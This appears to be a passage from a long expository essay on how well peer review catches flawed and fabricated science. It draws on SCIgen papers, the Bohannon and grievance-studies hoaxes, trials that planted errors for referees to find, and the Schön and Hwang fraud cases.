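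Other people then used the program in earnest. In *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, Labbé, Labbé and Portet describe SCIgen papers that appeared at real conferences and in the databases that index them. Such papers also helped make Ike Antkare, a fictitious researcher, one of the most highly cited scientists of modern times. *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* points out that users of subscription databases generally assume the publishers vouch for the contents. In February 2014, Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* reported that two large publishers, Springer and IEEE, were withdrawing papers that Cyril Labbé had identified.

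Cabanac and Labbé (2021) searched more widely in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. They estimated the rate at 75 per million papers in computing. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without a warning, and sometimes charging for them. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* gives a later total of more than 280.

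Cabanac and Labbé found signs that people had added genuine papers to the bibliographies, which raises the citation counts of whoever wrote them. The people who submitted the SCIgen papers wanted credit and had no reason to disclose what they had done, so their papers were frauds rather than hoaxes. The counts of SCIgen papers don't show how many reached a referee, or how many similar ones referees rejected. But a reader with some knowledge of computing can recognise a SCIgen paper within a paragraph or two, so many of those that stayed on sale probably had hardly any readers.

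### John Bohannon's cancer drug

John Bohannon, a science journalist, came closer to testing referees. In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, which *Science* published in October 2013, he described submitting versions of one flawed paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read. The ones he chose charged authors for publication. In each version, invented authors at invented African institutions reported that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Bohannon changed the chemical, the lichen and the type of cancer cell between versions but kept the flaws.

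The flaws were visible in the paper itself, where the text described an effect that grew with the dose but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The paper also reported that the chemical made cancer cells more sensitive to radiation, but the untreated comparison cells had received no radiation, so radiation alone could explain the difference. Molecular biologists at Harvard had read the draft and helped Bohannon make the faults obvious but dull. He thought that anyone who could read a basic graph and knew more than school chemistry should have caught them immediately.

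The paper was accepted by 157 journals and rejected by 98. Another 29 journals seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. Bohannon saw signs of review at 106 of the 255 journals that reached a decision, and about 70% of those accepted the paper. Referees commented on the scientific problems in only 36 cases, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway.

The table below combines these figures, assuming that all 36 critical reports came from journals that reached a decision. Some numbers are approximate because the 70% is rounded.

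| What the journal did | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of review | about 83 | about 66 | 149 |
| Referees missed the scientific problems | about 58 | about 12 | 70 |
| Referees noticed a scientific problem | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| All | 157 | 98 | 255 |

Some of the 157 acceptances came from journals that did not review the paper, and others came from journals whose referees missed the flaws. When a paper was reviewed, referees noticed a scientific problem 34% of the time. Most of the other reports dealt with layout, formatting and language.

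Journals with no sign of review rejected the paper more often (about 44%) than those whose referees missed the flaws (about 17%). Some editors probably read it, saw how bad it was and rejected it without sending it to referees, as BMJ editors do with weak submissions. Editors, not referees, were at fault in the 16 acceptances that followed a critical report.

Bohannon tested no subscription journals, so his results could not support the conclusion many readers drew, that open access had damaged peer review. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, pointed out that *Science* itself had published a widely criticised paper on bacteria that supposedly built arsenic into their DNA. In Bohannon's own article, the biologist David Roos strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done no better, but the study could not show that either.

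The sample was also skewed towards bad journals. Bohannon took 137 of the 304 journals from publishers that the librarian Jeffrey Beall had listed as predatory, meaning they charged authors fees but provided little or no review. Among journals that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that was supposed to screen for quality. *PLOS ONE* questioned the paper's ethics and then rejected it. Referees at good journals may therefore notice such flaws much more than 34% of the time. Controlled trials of referees measure this more reliably.

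### The grievance studies papers

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers in 2017 and 2018 for journals on gender, race, sexuality and similar subjects. (Peter Boghossian, who taught philosophy at Portland State University, is not the Paul Boghossian who answered Fish.) They called these fields "grievance studies" and believed that scholars in them rewarded fashionable conclusions regardless of the quality of the argument. Boghossian and Lindsay had already published a nonsense article in 2017, but critics replied that it proved nothing about gender studies because the journal charged authors fees. The three targeted established journals with the new papers.

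By the time the hoax stopped in October 2018, journals had published four papers and accepted three more. Seven others were still under review, in revision or waiting to be submitted to a new journal, and the authors had given up on six after rejections. The seven successful papers differed a good deal in what a referee had to believe to accept them.

| Subject | Journal | Main support |
|---|---|---|
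| Sexual behaviour of dogs in parks and their owners' reactions | *Gender, Place & Culture* | Invented observations |
| Men at restaurants with scantily dressed waitresses | *Sex Roles* | Invented fieldwork |
| Men's use of sex toys and their attitudes to transgender people | *Sexuality & Culture* | Invented interviews |
| Bodybuilding for fat people | *Fat Studies* | Argument |
| Why satire of social justice scholarship is unethical | *Hypatia* | Argument |
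| Feminist solidarity, adapted from a chapter of *Mein Kampf* | *Affilia* | Argument |
| Feminist spirituality | *Journal of Poetry Therapy* | Poems and an invented personal story |

Three of the four published papers relied on invented data. In the dog park paper, a fictitious researcher claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours in the parks of Portland, Oregon, and to have inspected nearly 10,000 dogs while questioning their owners. Referees couldn't have known that this research never took place, but they could have calculated that it required a new dog every six minutes. They could also judge the paper's absurd conclusion that dog training offers lessons for curbing sexual violence by men.

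The hoaxers' case is strongest on the papers' arguments. They reported that their first, crude hoaxes failed, and that they succeeded after learning to support objectionable conclusions with citations to published work. They thought this made matters worse, because they could find whatever support they needed in existing scholarship. Although they were outsiders writing a paper roughly every two weeks, *Hypatia*, a leading journal of feminist philosophy, accepted one. They also quoted revealing comments from referees. Another paper, which *Hypatia* did not accept, proposed that privileged students might sit on the floor in chains. A referee worried that treating those students with compassion would put their needs back at the centre, a comment that invented data cannot excuse.

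Critics answered that the authors couldn't show these fields were worse than economics or medicine, because they had sent nothing to journals in other fields. Referees who encourage an inexperienced author are not necessarily endorsing the thesis. On the *Mein Kampf* paper, critics said that the authors had rewritten the chapter until little remained except advice on holding a movement together, which a person can approve of without approving of Hitler. The authors were campaigning against these fields, which is a reason to check their choice of quotations. To their credit, they made the papers and the referees' reports public.

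The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz used this material to reconstruct the project as an experiment in *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2021). He found that journals with higher impact factors, whose recent articles are cited more on average, were more likely to reject the papers. Papers that claimed to report empirical data were more likely to be accepted. He also found that the hoaxers had improved their manuscripts by following referees' advice, until the line between a hoax and a serious paper blurred.

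Lagerspetz's finding about data fits Boghossian and Nagel's distinction, since referees were more lenient where they had to take something on trust. But the finding is weak evidence, because there were only 20 papers and the authors did not randomly choose which would contain data. They were also learning as they went, so practice may explain some of the difference.

If the referees' advice improved a hoax paper, accepting that paper was less foolish. The authors would reply that they had set out to publish well-written defences of foolish theses. Settling this requires reading each paper and deciding whether its argument holds, and people's opinions of the field tend to influence their answers. The acceptances at *Hypatia*, *Affilia* and *Fat Studies* are the ones worth arguing about, because the referees there could see nearly everything they needed to judge the papers.

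Readers exposed the dog park paper soon after publication. People mocked it on social media, the news site Campus Reform reported on it, and a *Wall Street Journal* writer began to investigate. The authors then ended the project early.

### What an accepted hoax can prove

Journalists report the hoaxes that journals accept but seldom hear of those that journals reject. Suppose each journal catches a nonsense paper 80% of the time. An author who tries five journals in turn has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8⁵), and an 89% chance after ten. So a hoax can be accepted even when referees are fairly careful.

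Bohannon reported the outcome of every submission. Pluckrose and her colleagues reported what happened to all 20 of their papers, but they had submitted some to more than one journal. Seven acceptances out of 20 papers therefore overstates the chance that any single journal would accept a given paper.

A full count of acceptances must also be compared with the acceptance rate for sound papers to show how well a journal tells the two apart. A journal that accepts 35% of hoax papers is distinguishing them fairly well if it accepts 90% of sound ones, but not at all if it accepts 35% of those too. None of the four hoaxes included similar sound papers, so their results don't show how often journals wrongly reject sound work.

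Hoaxes also do harm. Sokal acknowledged that professional communities depend on trust and that deception undermines it, though he had not invented any evidence. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian fabricated a good deal of evidence, and the journals retracted their published papers. Portland State University also found that Boghossian had broken its rules on research with human subjects, because he had experimented on editors and referees without its approval. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by working with a journal's editors, who can send one flawed manuscript to many referees and count the flaws each one finds.

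## Trials with planted errors and altered author names, 1998 to 2022

In the late 1990s, two medical journals ran large trials in which they planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many each referee reported. Others have since used the same method to test language models that write reviews. Researchers have also sent referees the same manuscript with two different results, or under different authors' names, to see whether these changes affected the verdict.

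### How many errors referees found

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the BMJ was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees, 221 of whom returned reviews. Smith reported in a 1997 editorial, a year before the full results appeared, that the median referee found two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

Godlee mainly tested whether referees do better when they can't see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Referees in one group didn't know they were in a study and performed no differently from the others, so the low scores probably weren't caused by referees making less effort for an experiment.

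In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, also published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues tested referees with a completely fabricated manuscript. The manuscript reported that propranolol, a common heart drug, relieved the pain of acute migraine. Baxt's team put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 referees of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

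Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, described the largest of these trials, which involved just over 600 BMJ referees. They took three published papers reporting trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Every referee received the same three papers over several months. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article about peer review, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper.

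| Trial | Referees who replied | Errors counted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Baxt | 203 | 10 major | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 for each paper | 9 major | 29% to 33% |

The three results are similar, but they don't establish a general detection rate, because the researchers decided how difficult to make the errors. The referees in the largest trial were also volunteers. About half of those Schroter approached agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11 on average) than those who continued (2.67). The volunteers knew the papers were part of a study. Some searched for related work, found the original article, and either assumed the paper must be good or realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder.

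All three trials also measured how well reviewers detected errors that a careful reader could see in the text, and a competent fabrication may contain no such errors.

### Errors of method and contradictions

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analysed which errors the referees had reported. In all three papers, the referees found biased randomisation most often. A trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, because doctors who can influence the assignment may give the new treatment to healthier patients and make it look better than it is. People who learn to appraise clinical trials learn to check this early. The referees were particularly bad at detecting errors about the study's context, such as a poor case for doing it.

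Contradictions are harder to find. For *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked readers to look for discrepancies in the published report of STAR-heart, a trial of bone marrow stem cells for heart failure. Nobody had planted errors in the report. Cole's team defined a discrepancy as two or more statements or results that cannot all be true. They approached 343 journal readers in seven countries, and 260, from medical students to professors, agreed to examine the tables and figures.

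Between them, the readers found 39 discrepancies. On average, each reader missed 95% of these and found about two. Only 11.5% found four or more. Readers who spent longer on the task or had published more papers tended to do better, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.13, where 1 would be perfect).

These readers knew they were looking for contradictions, yet they found a much smaller share of them than the BMJ's referees found of the planted errors. This may be partly because there were 39 contradictions, and people who had found two or three may have felt they had done enough. The tasks also differ. A referee can ask whether the randomisation was sound in any trial, but a contradiction involves two numbers that each look fine alone, like the ages in Darsee's family tree. To find it, readers have to compare the right pair, and a paper with a few hundred numbers contains tens of thousands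 of pairs.

An earlier analysis of stem cell trials had found that those with the most discrepancies tended to report the largest benefits. Some scientists had told Cole's group to set that analysis aside because everyone makes small mistakes. Later in 2015, the group published *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*. Three scientists searched 50 retracted trial reports and 50 others from the same journals without knowing which were which, and found 348 discrepancies in the retracted reports and 131 in the others. This was close to the study of ordinary papers that Stewart and Feder had called for. The comparison suggests that contradictions are a warning sign, but that they are too common in ordinary papers to show that someone has fabricated data.

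Times Higher Education reported that a reader almost immediately found three mistakes in Cole's own paper, in rounding, labelling and a graph. The reader wondered whether the group had planted them to test people's alertness, but it hadn't.

### Did referees stop once they had seen enough?

Referees might also have noticed more errors than they listed. Letters from Greenhalgh and Wells in Times Higher Education include an account by Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, who had received the paper with eight errors without knowing that it was part of a BMJ experiment. She recalled telling the editors that it had several fatal flaws, listing three of them, and offering a fuller list, which they never asked for. She was sure that many other referees had done the same.

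Her explanation is plausible, and Schroter and colleagues accept that some referees may have stopped after finding enough to condemn a paper. Comparing referees who recommended rejection with those who didn't provides a partial test. A referee who thinks a paper can be saved has good reason to list every fault, because the authors will need to correct them. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, these referees should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection.

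Referees who recommended rejection listed more of the planted errors than the other referees did. In each of the three papers, over 60% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the rest. Baxt's figures for the migraine manuscript show the same pattern.

| Recommendation | Referees | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
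| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

Greenhalgh may still be right about the referees who rejected the papers. Referees who see more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so this group would have the longest lists even if many of its members had stopped early. The 39% is best read as a minimum. But her explanation can't account for the referees who didn't reject the papers. The 15 who wanted to accept the migraine paper failed to mention more than four fifths of its major errors.

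Greenhalgh complained more broadly that the BMJ's staff treated refereeing as a technical task of spotting errors, when it is a matter of judgement. An editor who has heard about three fatal flaws does not need the other five to reject a paper, and the referees do look better if we count their recommendations instead of the errors they found. For the second of Schroter's papers, 76% of the untrained referees recommended rejection. If an editor consulted two of them and they judged independently, the chance that neither would recommend rejection is only about 6%.

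The economist Kevin Boudreau takes a similar view of the wider evidence in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a draft chapter revised in January 2026 that examines 52 published experiments on peer review. He concludes that referees are more reliable at keeping out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and rejects the common opinion that peer review is highly ineffective. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of JAMA, held that opinion strongly. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes him as saying that if peer review were a drug, regulators would never allow it onto the market.

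The verdicts in these trials are consistent with Boudreau's claim but can't confirm it, because the trials, like the hoaxes, included no sound manuscript for comparison. Peters and Ceci's results are a reason to worry that referees also reject a lot of sound work.

### Training and checklists

The BMJ ran its largest trial to find out whether training helps reviewers. After the reviewers had assessed the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group to a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial. They posted a second group a package to study at home and gave a third group nothing. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

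| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 | Recommended rejecting paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped referees find roughly one more error out of nine. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained referees had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each referee's initial performance. At the workshops, 81% of those who gave an opinion expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

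The trained referees found more of the planted errors, so they had learned something, but they also became harsher. A day spent discussing what is wrong with clinical trials could make people more willing to reject good ones. The BMJ did not measure that effect, because it gave the referees no sound manuscript to review.

Detailed checklists have a larger effect. In a test with 120 manuscripts of clinical trials, early-career researchers used an online tool that took them through the items a trial report should contain. They identified 84% of the inadequately reported items, whereas the journals' referees had mentioned 19%. The early-career researchers also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate items, compared with 20% for the referees.

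The referees' 19% and 20% are almost identical, so their reports contained hardly any information about which items were inadequate. This is a harsh way to score them, because they had written ordinary reviews without working through a list. Still, an editor who assumed that any item the referees had not mentioned was adequate would have been wrong very often. The checklist made people look at each item, which general advice on reviewing doesn't do, but it would not help with a fabricated trial whose author had completed every item.

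### Why a third referee adds less than expected

Editors already have a simple way to catch more errors, which is to ask more people. If each referee has a chance *q* of finding a particular error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* referees finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In the first of Schroter's papers, referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, so *q*, the chance that one referee finds a given error, is about 29%. That chance would rise to 50% with two referees, 64% with three, and 95% with nine. Three referees would have about a 2% chance of finding all nine errors between them.

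This calculation uses the same chance of detection for every error, so it is too optimistic when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each referee has a 65% chance of finding each of three easy errors and an 11% chance of finding each of the other six. These figures are invented, and chosen to keep the average at 29%.

| | One referee | Three referees |
|---|---|---|
| All nine errors, if equally hard | 29% | 64% |
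| Three easy errors | 65% | 96% |
| Six hard errors | 11% | 30% |
| All nine errors in the uneven case | 29% | 52% |

Each extra referee mostly finds the same easy errors again. Three referees together find 52% of the errors rather than the 64% that the simple formula predicts, and it would take nine referees to have a 64% chance of finding a hard error. If some errors were obvious to everyone and the rest were invisible, a hundred referees would find no more errors than one referee would.

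Cole's comparison of retracted and unretracted reports shows that this happens in practice. Of the 479 discrepancies, 62% were found by only one of the three scientists, 16% by two and 14% by all three, which leaves 8% unaccounted for. If all the discrepancies had been equally hard to find, the figures of 62% and 16% would mean that each scientist had about a one in five chance of finding any of them. All three scientists would then have found only 1.4% of the discrepancies. They found ten times that share, so some discrepancies must have been much easier to find than the rest.

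Additional readers can be useful, since 62% of the discrepancies were noticed by only one person and would have been missed without that person. More readers help most when they look for different things, so an editor who already has two specialists may gain more from a statistician than from a third specialist. Each reader had a 5% chance of finding a given contradiction in the STAR-heart report, so three readers would have a 14% chance, and 14 readers would have about an even chance. Journals can't recruit that many referees for each paper, but a published paper may have thousands of readers. Cole and colleagues therefore wanted journals to make it easier for readers to share the problems they notice.

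Referees also differ in how many errors they report. For the first of Schroter's papers, *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores were spread) of 1.9 errors. If all the referees had been equally good and differed only by luck, it would have been about 1.4 at most. An author's chance of facing a careful panel therefore depends a good deal on which referees the editor picks. Some of the spread may come from people like Greenhalgh, who saw more than they wrote down.

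### A welcome result

Mahoney's small experiment in the 1970s had suggested that referees read more critically when they dislike the result. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2010 and summarised by EASE, an association of science editors. They fabricated a report of a well-designed clinical trial and planted errors in it. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the manuscripts were otherwise identical. The editors of two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, let Emerson send the report to their referees, and 210 returned reviews.

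| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average rating of the (identical) method | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The referees found half as many errors in the version with the positive result. This is partly defensible. When a trial finds no difference, a sensible reader checks whether it could have found one, and may notice other faults along the way. Some referees of the positive version may also have noticed an error but thought it too small to mention in a favourable report. These reasons don't justify the different ratings that referees gave to the two versions' methods, which were identical.

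This matters more for fabrication than for honest research, because fabricators can choose their result. If they choose one the field hopes for, they can expect lighter scrutiny and a better chance of acceptance. Four in five referees recommended publishing even the less popular version of Emerson's manuscript, which described a trial that had never taken place.

### A famous author

Kanu Okike and colleagues used a similar fabricated manuscript to test the effect of prestige, and reported the results in JAMA in 2016. The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Okike's team randomly assigned referees for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* to see the manuscript with or without their names, and 119 completed reviews. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Referees who saw the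 names also rated the methods more highly, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the planted errors they found.

Emerson's referees reported fewer errors when a paper had a positive result. Okike's referees judged a paper more favorably when it had famous authors, with no clear change in the number of errors they reported. They may have read just as carefully and then given the authors the benefit of the doubt. But they found few errors in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

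Jürgen Huber and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Nobel and Novice* (2022). They used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Smith and Inoua both helped design the experiment. The team invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a journal, and over 500 did so. Each referee received the same text with only Smith named as author, only Inoua named, or no author named.

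A famous name in the invitation might have attracted a different kind of referee, so Huber made his main comparison among referees whose invitations had not named an author. Of these, 23% recommended rejection when the paper showed Smith's name, 48% when it showed no name, and 65% when it showed Inoua's.

Compared with the version without a name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and the unknown Inoua's name raised it by 17. Huber's experiment makes Armstrong's explanation of the Peters and Ceci rejections more believable, although economists in 2022 may not behave like psychologists forty years earlier. A bias against unknown authors may also explain an odd result in Godlee's trial, where referees who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend rejection than those who could not. Those authors may not have been well known, but the difference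 was only borderline statistically significant and could be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether the referees were being unreasonable. In Mercier's view, a Nobel laureate's earlier work is some evidence about his next paper. It is most relevant to what a referee can't check, such as whether the authors collected the data as they describe, and much less relevant to whether an argument holds, which referees can judge for themselves. Editors also know who wrote the paper, so if the referee and the editor both allow for the author's reputation, it counts twice.

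The main concern is how much a respected name protects a fabricated paper. Huber's paper was genuine and nobody had established how good it was, so we can't say which referees judged it most accurately. Okike's manuscript was entirely invented, and the names of two respected surgeons raised its acceptance rate by 19 percentage points. Darsee's manuscripts carried Harvard's name and often those of eminent co-authors.

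Many journals hide authors' names from referees, but this doesn't always work. In his 1997 editorial, Smith reported that new studies of the practice had managed to hide names in only about half to two thirds of cases, and it is now easier to identify an author by searching for the paper's title online. Hiding names may make verdicts fairer to people like Inoua, but neither Godlee nor Okike found that it helped referees notice more errors.

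## Fabricated discoveries in Science and Nature, 1998 to 2024

In the planted-error trials, researchers deliberately added errors to manuscripts. A scientist who invents a result to advance a career tries to leave no errors, and usually knows what the field hopes to find. Jan Hendrik Schön, Hwang Woo-suk and Ranga Dias each published discoveries in *Science* or *Nature* that would have been among the most important of their time if real. Inquiries later found that all three had fabricated or falsified data.

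### Jan Hendrik Schön's transistors

Schön, a young German physicist, joined Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1998 to work with Bertram Batlogg, a respected specialist in superconductivity. Schön made field-effect transistors, which are switches with a thin insulating layer between a semiconductor and a metal electrode called the gate. A voltage on the gate draws electric charges to the surface of the semiconductor, where they carry current. A higher voltage draws more charges, until the insulator breaks down and the device fails.

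Schön said his aluminium oxide coatings on organic (carbon-based) crystals withstood much stronger electric fields than anyone else's. He claimed that these fields drew so many charges to the surface that materials which hardly conduct behaved like metals, and that some became superconductors when cooled, losing all electrical resistance. Scientists usually change a material in this way by adding other atoms to it, but Schön seemed to need only a voltage. A Princeton professor said Schön had "defeated chemistry", according to Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002). Schön also reported a laser made from an organic crystal and a transistor the size of a single molecule.

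Physicists had good reasons to want these results. Organic materials might replace silicon in computer chips, and many of Schön's measurements agreed with existing theory. Weiss reported in *Science News* that Paul McEuen of Cornell University, who later helped to expose Schön, had thought it the best work he had seen in his career. In *For whom the Bell tolls?*, Farrar (2002) counted 74 papers by Schön in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*.

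Some referees objected to Schön's papers. Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch specialist in superconductivity, told Salon that he had raised objections to one and that the journal published it anyway. In December 2001, Paul Solomon of IBM and colleagues wrote to *Nature* questioning the reasoning in another. The journal declined to print the letter, replying that it didn't disagree, that a referee had raised similar concerns, and that Schön had toned down his interpretation as a result. According to Farrar, Karl Ziemelis, the journal's physical sciences editor, said no referee had questioned the integrity of the data or reported a problem that would prevent publication.

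The referee's objection led to more modest claims in the paper that Solomon criticised, but it didn't test whether the measurements were real. If a theory doesn't explain a result, an author can propose a weaker theory and keep the result. Referees are used to this because real discoveries often come without a good explanation.

Other laboratories tried to repeat Schön's experiments and failed. Salon estimated that about 100 groups worked on his results and spent tens of millions of dollars. The failures did surprisingly little damage to his reputation. Goodstein (2002), a physicist who taught research ethics, explained in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* that results in this field depend heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample, so a failure in one sample proves nothing. Robert Dynes, a physicist in San Diego, assumed that the Bell Labs group had a secret it wasn't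 sharing. Schön's insulating layers came from an ordinary machine in his old laboratory in Konstanz, Germany, which made it easy to believe that he had stumbled on a trick he couldn't describe.

### Identical noise

Every real measurement contains noise, small random deviations caused by the instruments and surroundings. Two measurements of the same thing follow the same trend but have different noise. If each point on a graph is equally likely to fall above or below the trend, the chance that 20 points in a second experiment match the first experiment's sequence of points above and below is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. If the sizes of the deviations also match, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation.

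In April 2002, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo were preparing a patent on related work when they noticed that Schön had duplicated data. Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, heard about this and found identical noise in graphs of two experiments supposedly done at very different temperatures. McEuen then enlarged graphs from many of Schön's papers and found more matches. In May, he and Sohn alerted the journals, Schön, Batlogg and Bell Labs. Schön answered that he had sent the wrong figures by mistake.

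Klapwijk pointed out that a referee with only one of those papers could not have seen the match, and that different people probably refereed them. Even a reader with all 74 papers would have had 2,701 pairs to compare, and little reason to start before hearing that there were duplicates. Bell Labs had received some warnings in the autumn of 2001. Its research director told *Physics Today* that managers had attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping (*Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, 2002).

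Bell Labs appointed a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, and in September Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) delivered their *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*. They examined 24 allegations involving 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. Six others were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to publications. The allegations were that Schön had reused data for different materials and had reported results that were too precise for a real experiment or that contradicted known physics.

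The committee could not examine Schön's original measurements. He had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer had too little memory. No working devices survived. He had made and measured nearly everything alone, and no one else had witnessed the most important results. But the committee recovered early drafts of papers with the plotted numbers still embedded in the files.

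The committee used those numbers to check a graph in a paper on polythiophene, a plastic that supposedly became superconducting. The graph showed the plastic's resistance at several densities of charge, and the committee found that dividing one curve by 3.96 reproduced another, except at one point. In a paper on carbon-60, a molecule shaped like a football, Schön had replaced measurements with a mathematical function. He told the committee that "a smoother curve would look much better".

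Schön admitted many of the substitutions but insisted he had seen the effects. The committee wrote that it could not directly confirm or refute his claims because nothing remained to test. Bell Labs fired him, and journals retracted at least 28 of his papers.

### The prizes

While other laboratories were failing to repeat his work, Schön received the Otto-Klung-Weberbank Prize and the Braunschweig Prize in 2001 and the Materials Research Society's Outstanding Young Investigator Award in 2002. The committees or sponsors later withdrew all three. The society asked for its award back and Schön returned the money, according to MRS Bulletin's *MRS News* (2003).

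He was also due to receive the University of Illinois's McMillan Award in 2002, but Dan Ralph of Cornell, a member of the award committee, stopped it. Ralph told Salon that he and others had serious doubts about the science before McEuen found the duplications.

A prize committee generally has less evidence about a discovery than the journal's referees had. It sees published papers, nomination letters and the candidate's reputation, and can easily treat publication in *Nature* as proof that somebody has checked the data. If the referees took the data on trust, each award makes the next reader more confident without any further check of the data. Ralph's case suggests that one well-informed member can make a difference, though the committees for Schön's other prizes may also have had sceptics who said nothing or lost the argument.

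### Hwang Woo-suk's cloned stem cells

Hwang, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in *Science* in 2004 that his team had cloned a human embryo and obtained stem cells from it. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. To make a cloned embryo, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and induce the egg to divide. Stem cells from the embryo carry the DNA of whoever supplied the body cell.

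In 2005, Hwang announced 11 stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) matched to patients with diseases or spinal injuries. Doctors hoped that tissue grown from a patient's own DNA would not provoke an immune reaction. The claim was plausible because scientists had already cloned sheep, cattle and other mammals, and Hwang's laboratory had experience with animals. But his progress was remarkable. He had reported one line from 242 eggs in 2004, so 11 lines from 185 eggs was a fourteenfold improvement in little more than a year. The South Korean government named him its first "Supreme Scientist".

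Referees of the 2005 paper saw tables, DNA fingerprints and photographs of the cells. A DNA fingerprint records how a person's DNA varies at selected places, usually as a row of peaks on a graph. If the peaks from a stem cell line match those from a patient's skin cells, the line appears to come from that patient. The test is sensible, but it works only if one sample really came from the stem cell line and the other from the patient's skin.

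A former member of Hwang's team tipped off *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the South Korean broadcaster MBC. When the programme questioned how Hwang had obtained human eggs, many viewers were furious with the journalists, and advertisers withdrew. In early December 2005, anonymous users of a Korean biology website pointed out that the paper contained duplicate photographs of supposedly different cell lines, and then found suspicious similarities in the DNA fingerprints. Hwang called the duplicate photographs an honest mistake, but one of his co-authors, Roh Sung-il, soon said publicly that most of the lines did not exist.

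A Seoul National University inquiry reported in January 2006 that Hwang's team had no patient-matched stem cells. The photographs of 11 lines came from only two, both made from ordinary fertilised embryos. For most of the DNA fingerprints, somebody had divided one patient's cells between two tubes and labelled one tube as stem cells, so a match was guaranteed. The inquiry also found fabricated data in the 2004 paper. *Science* retracted both papers on 12 January, according to HealthDay's *Top scientific journal ponders tighter publishing guidelines*.

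No referee could have learned from reading the paper that the samples had been divided. It is less clear whether referees could have spotted the duplicate photographs. *Science*'s editors initially said that the duplicates had arrived with high-resolution images they requested after accepting the paper, in which case the referees never saw them. The editors planned to start checking some images for irregularities, but one editor said these checks would not have caught the duplicates in Hwang's paper, according to The Scientist's *Science speaks about cloning controversy*.

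Duplicated images don't always mean fraud. In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported in *Cell* that it had actually done what Hwang claimed. Within days, an anonymous reader found duplicated images in that paper too. The team said the duplications were mistakes made in a hurry. Other laboratories reported similar results in 2014, which showed that the method worked.

### The committee's advice on high-risk papers

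*Science* asked an outside committee chaired by John Brauman, a Stanford chemist, to examine how it had handled Hwang's papers. The committee read both original submissions, the referees' reports, the revisions and the editors' notes, according to Brauman's letter to the journal, printed in *News & Views item* (2006). Fodor reports in *Panel recommends changes at Science* that the committee found the editors had followed their procedures.

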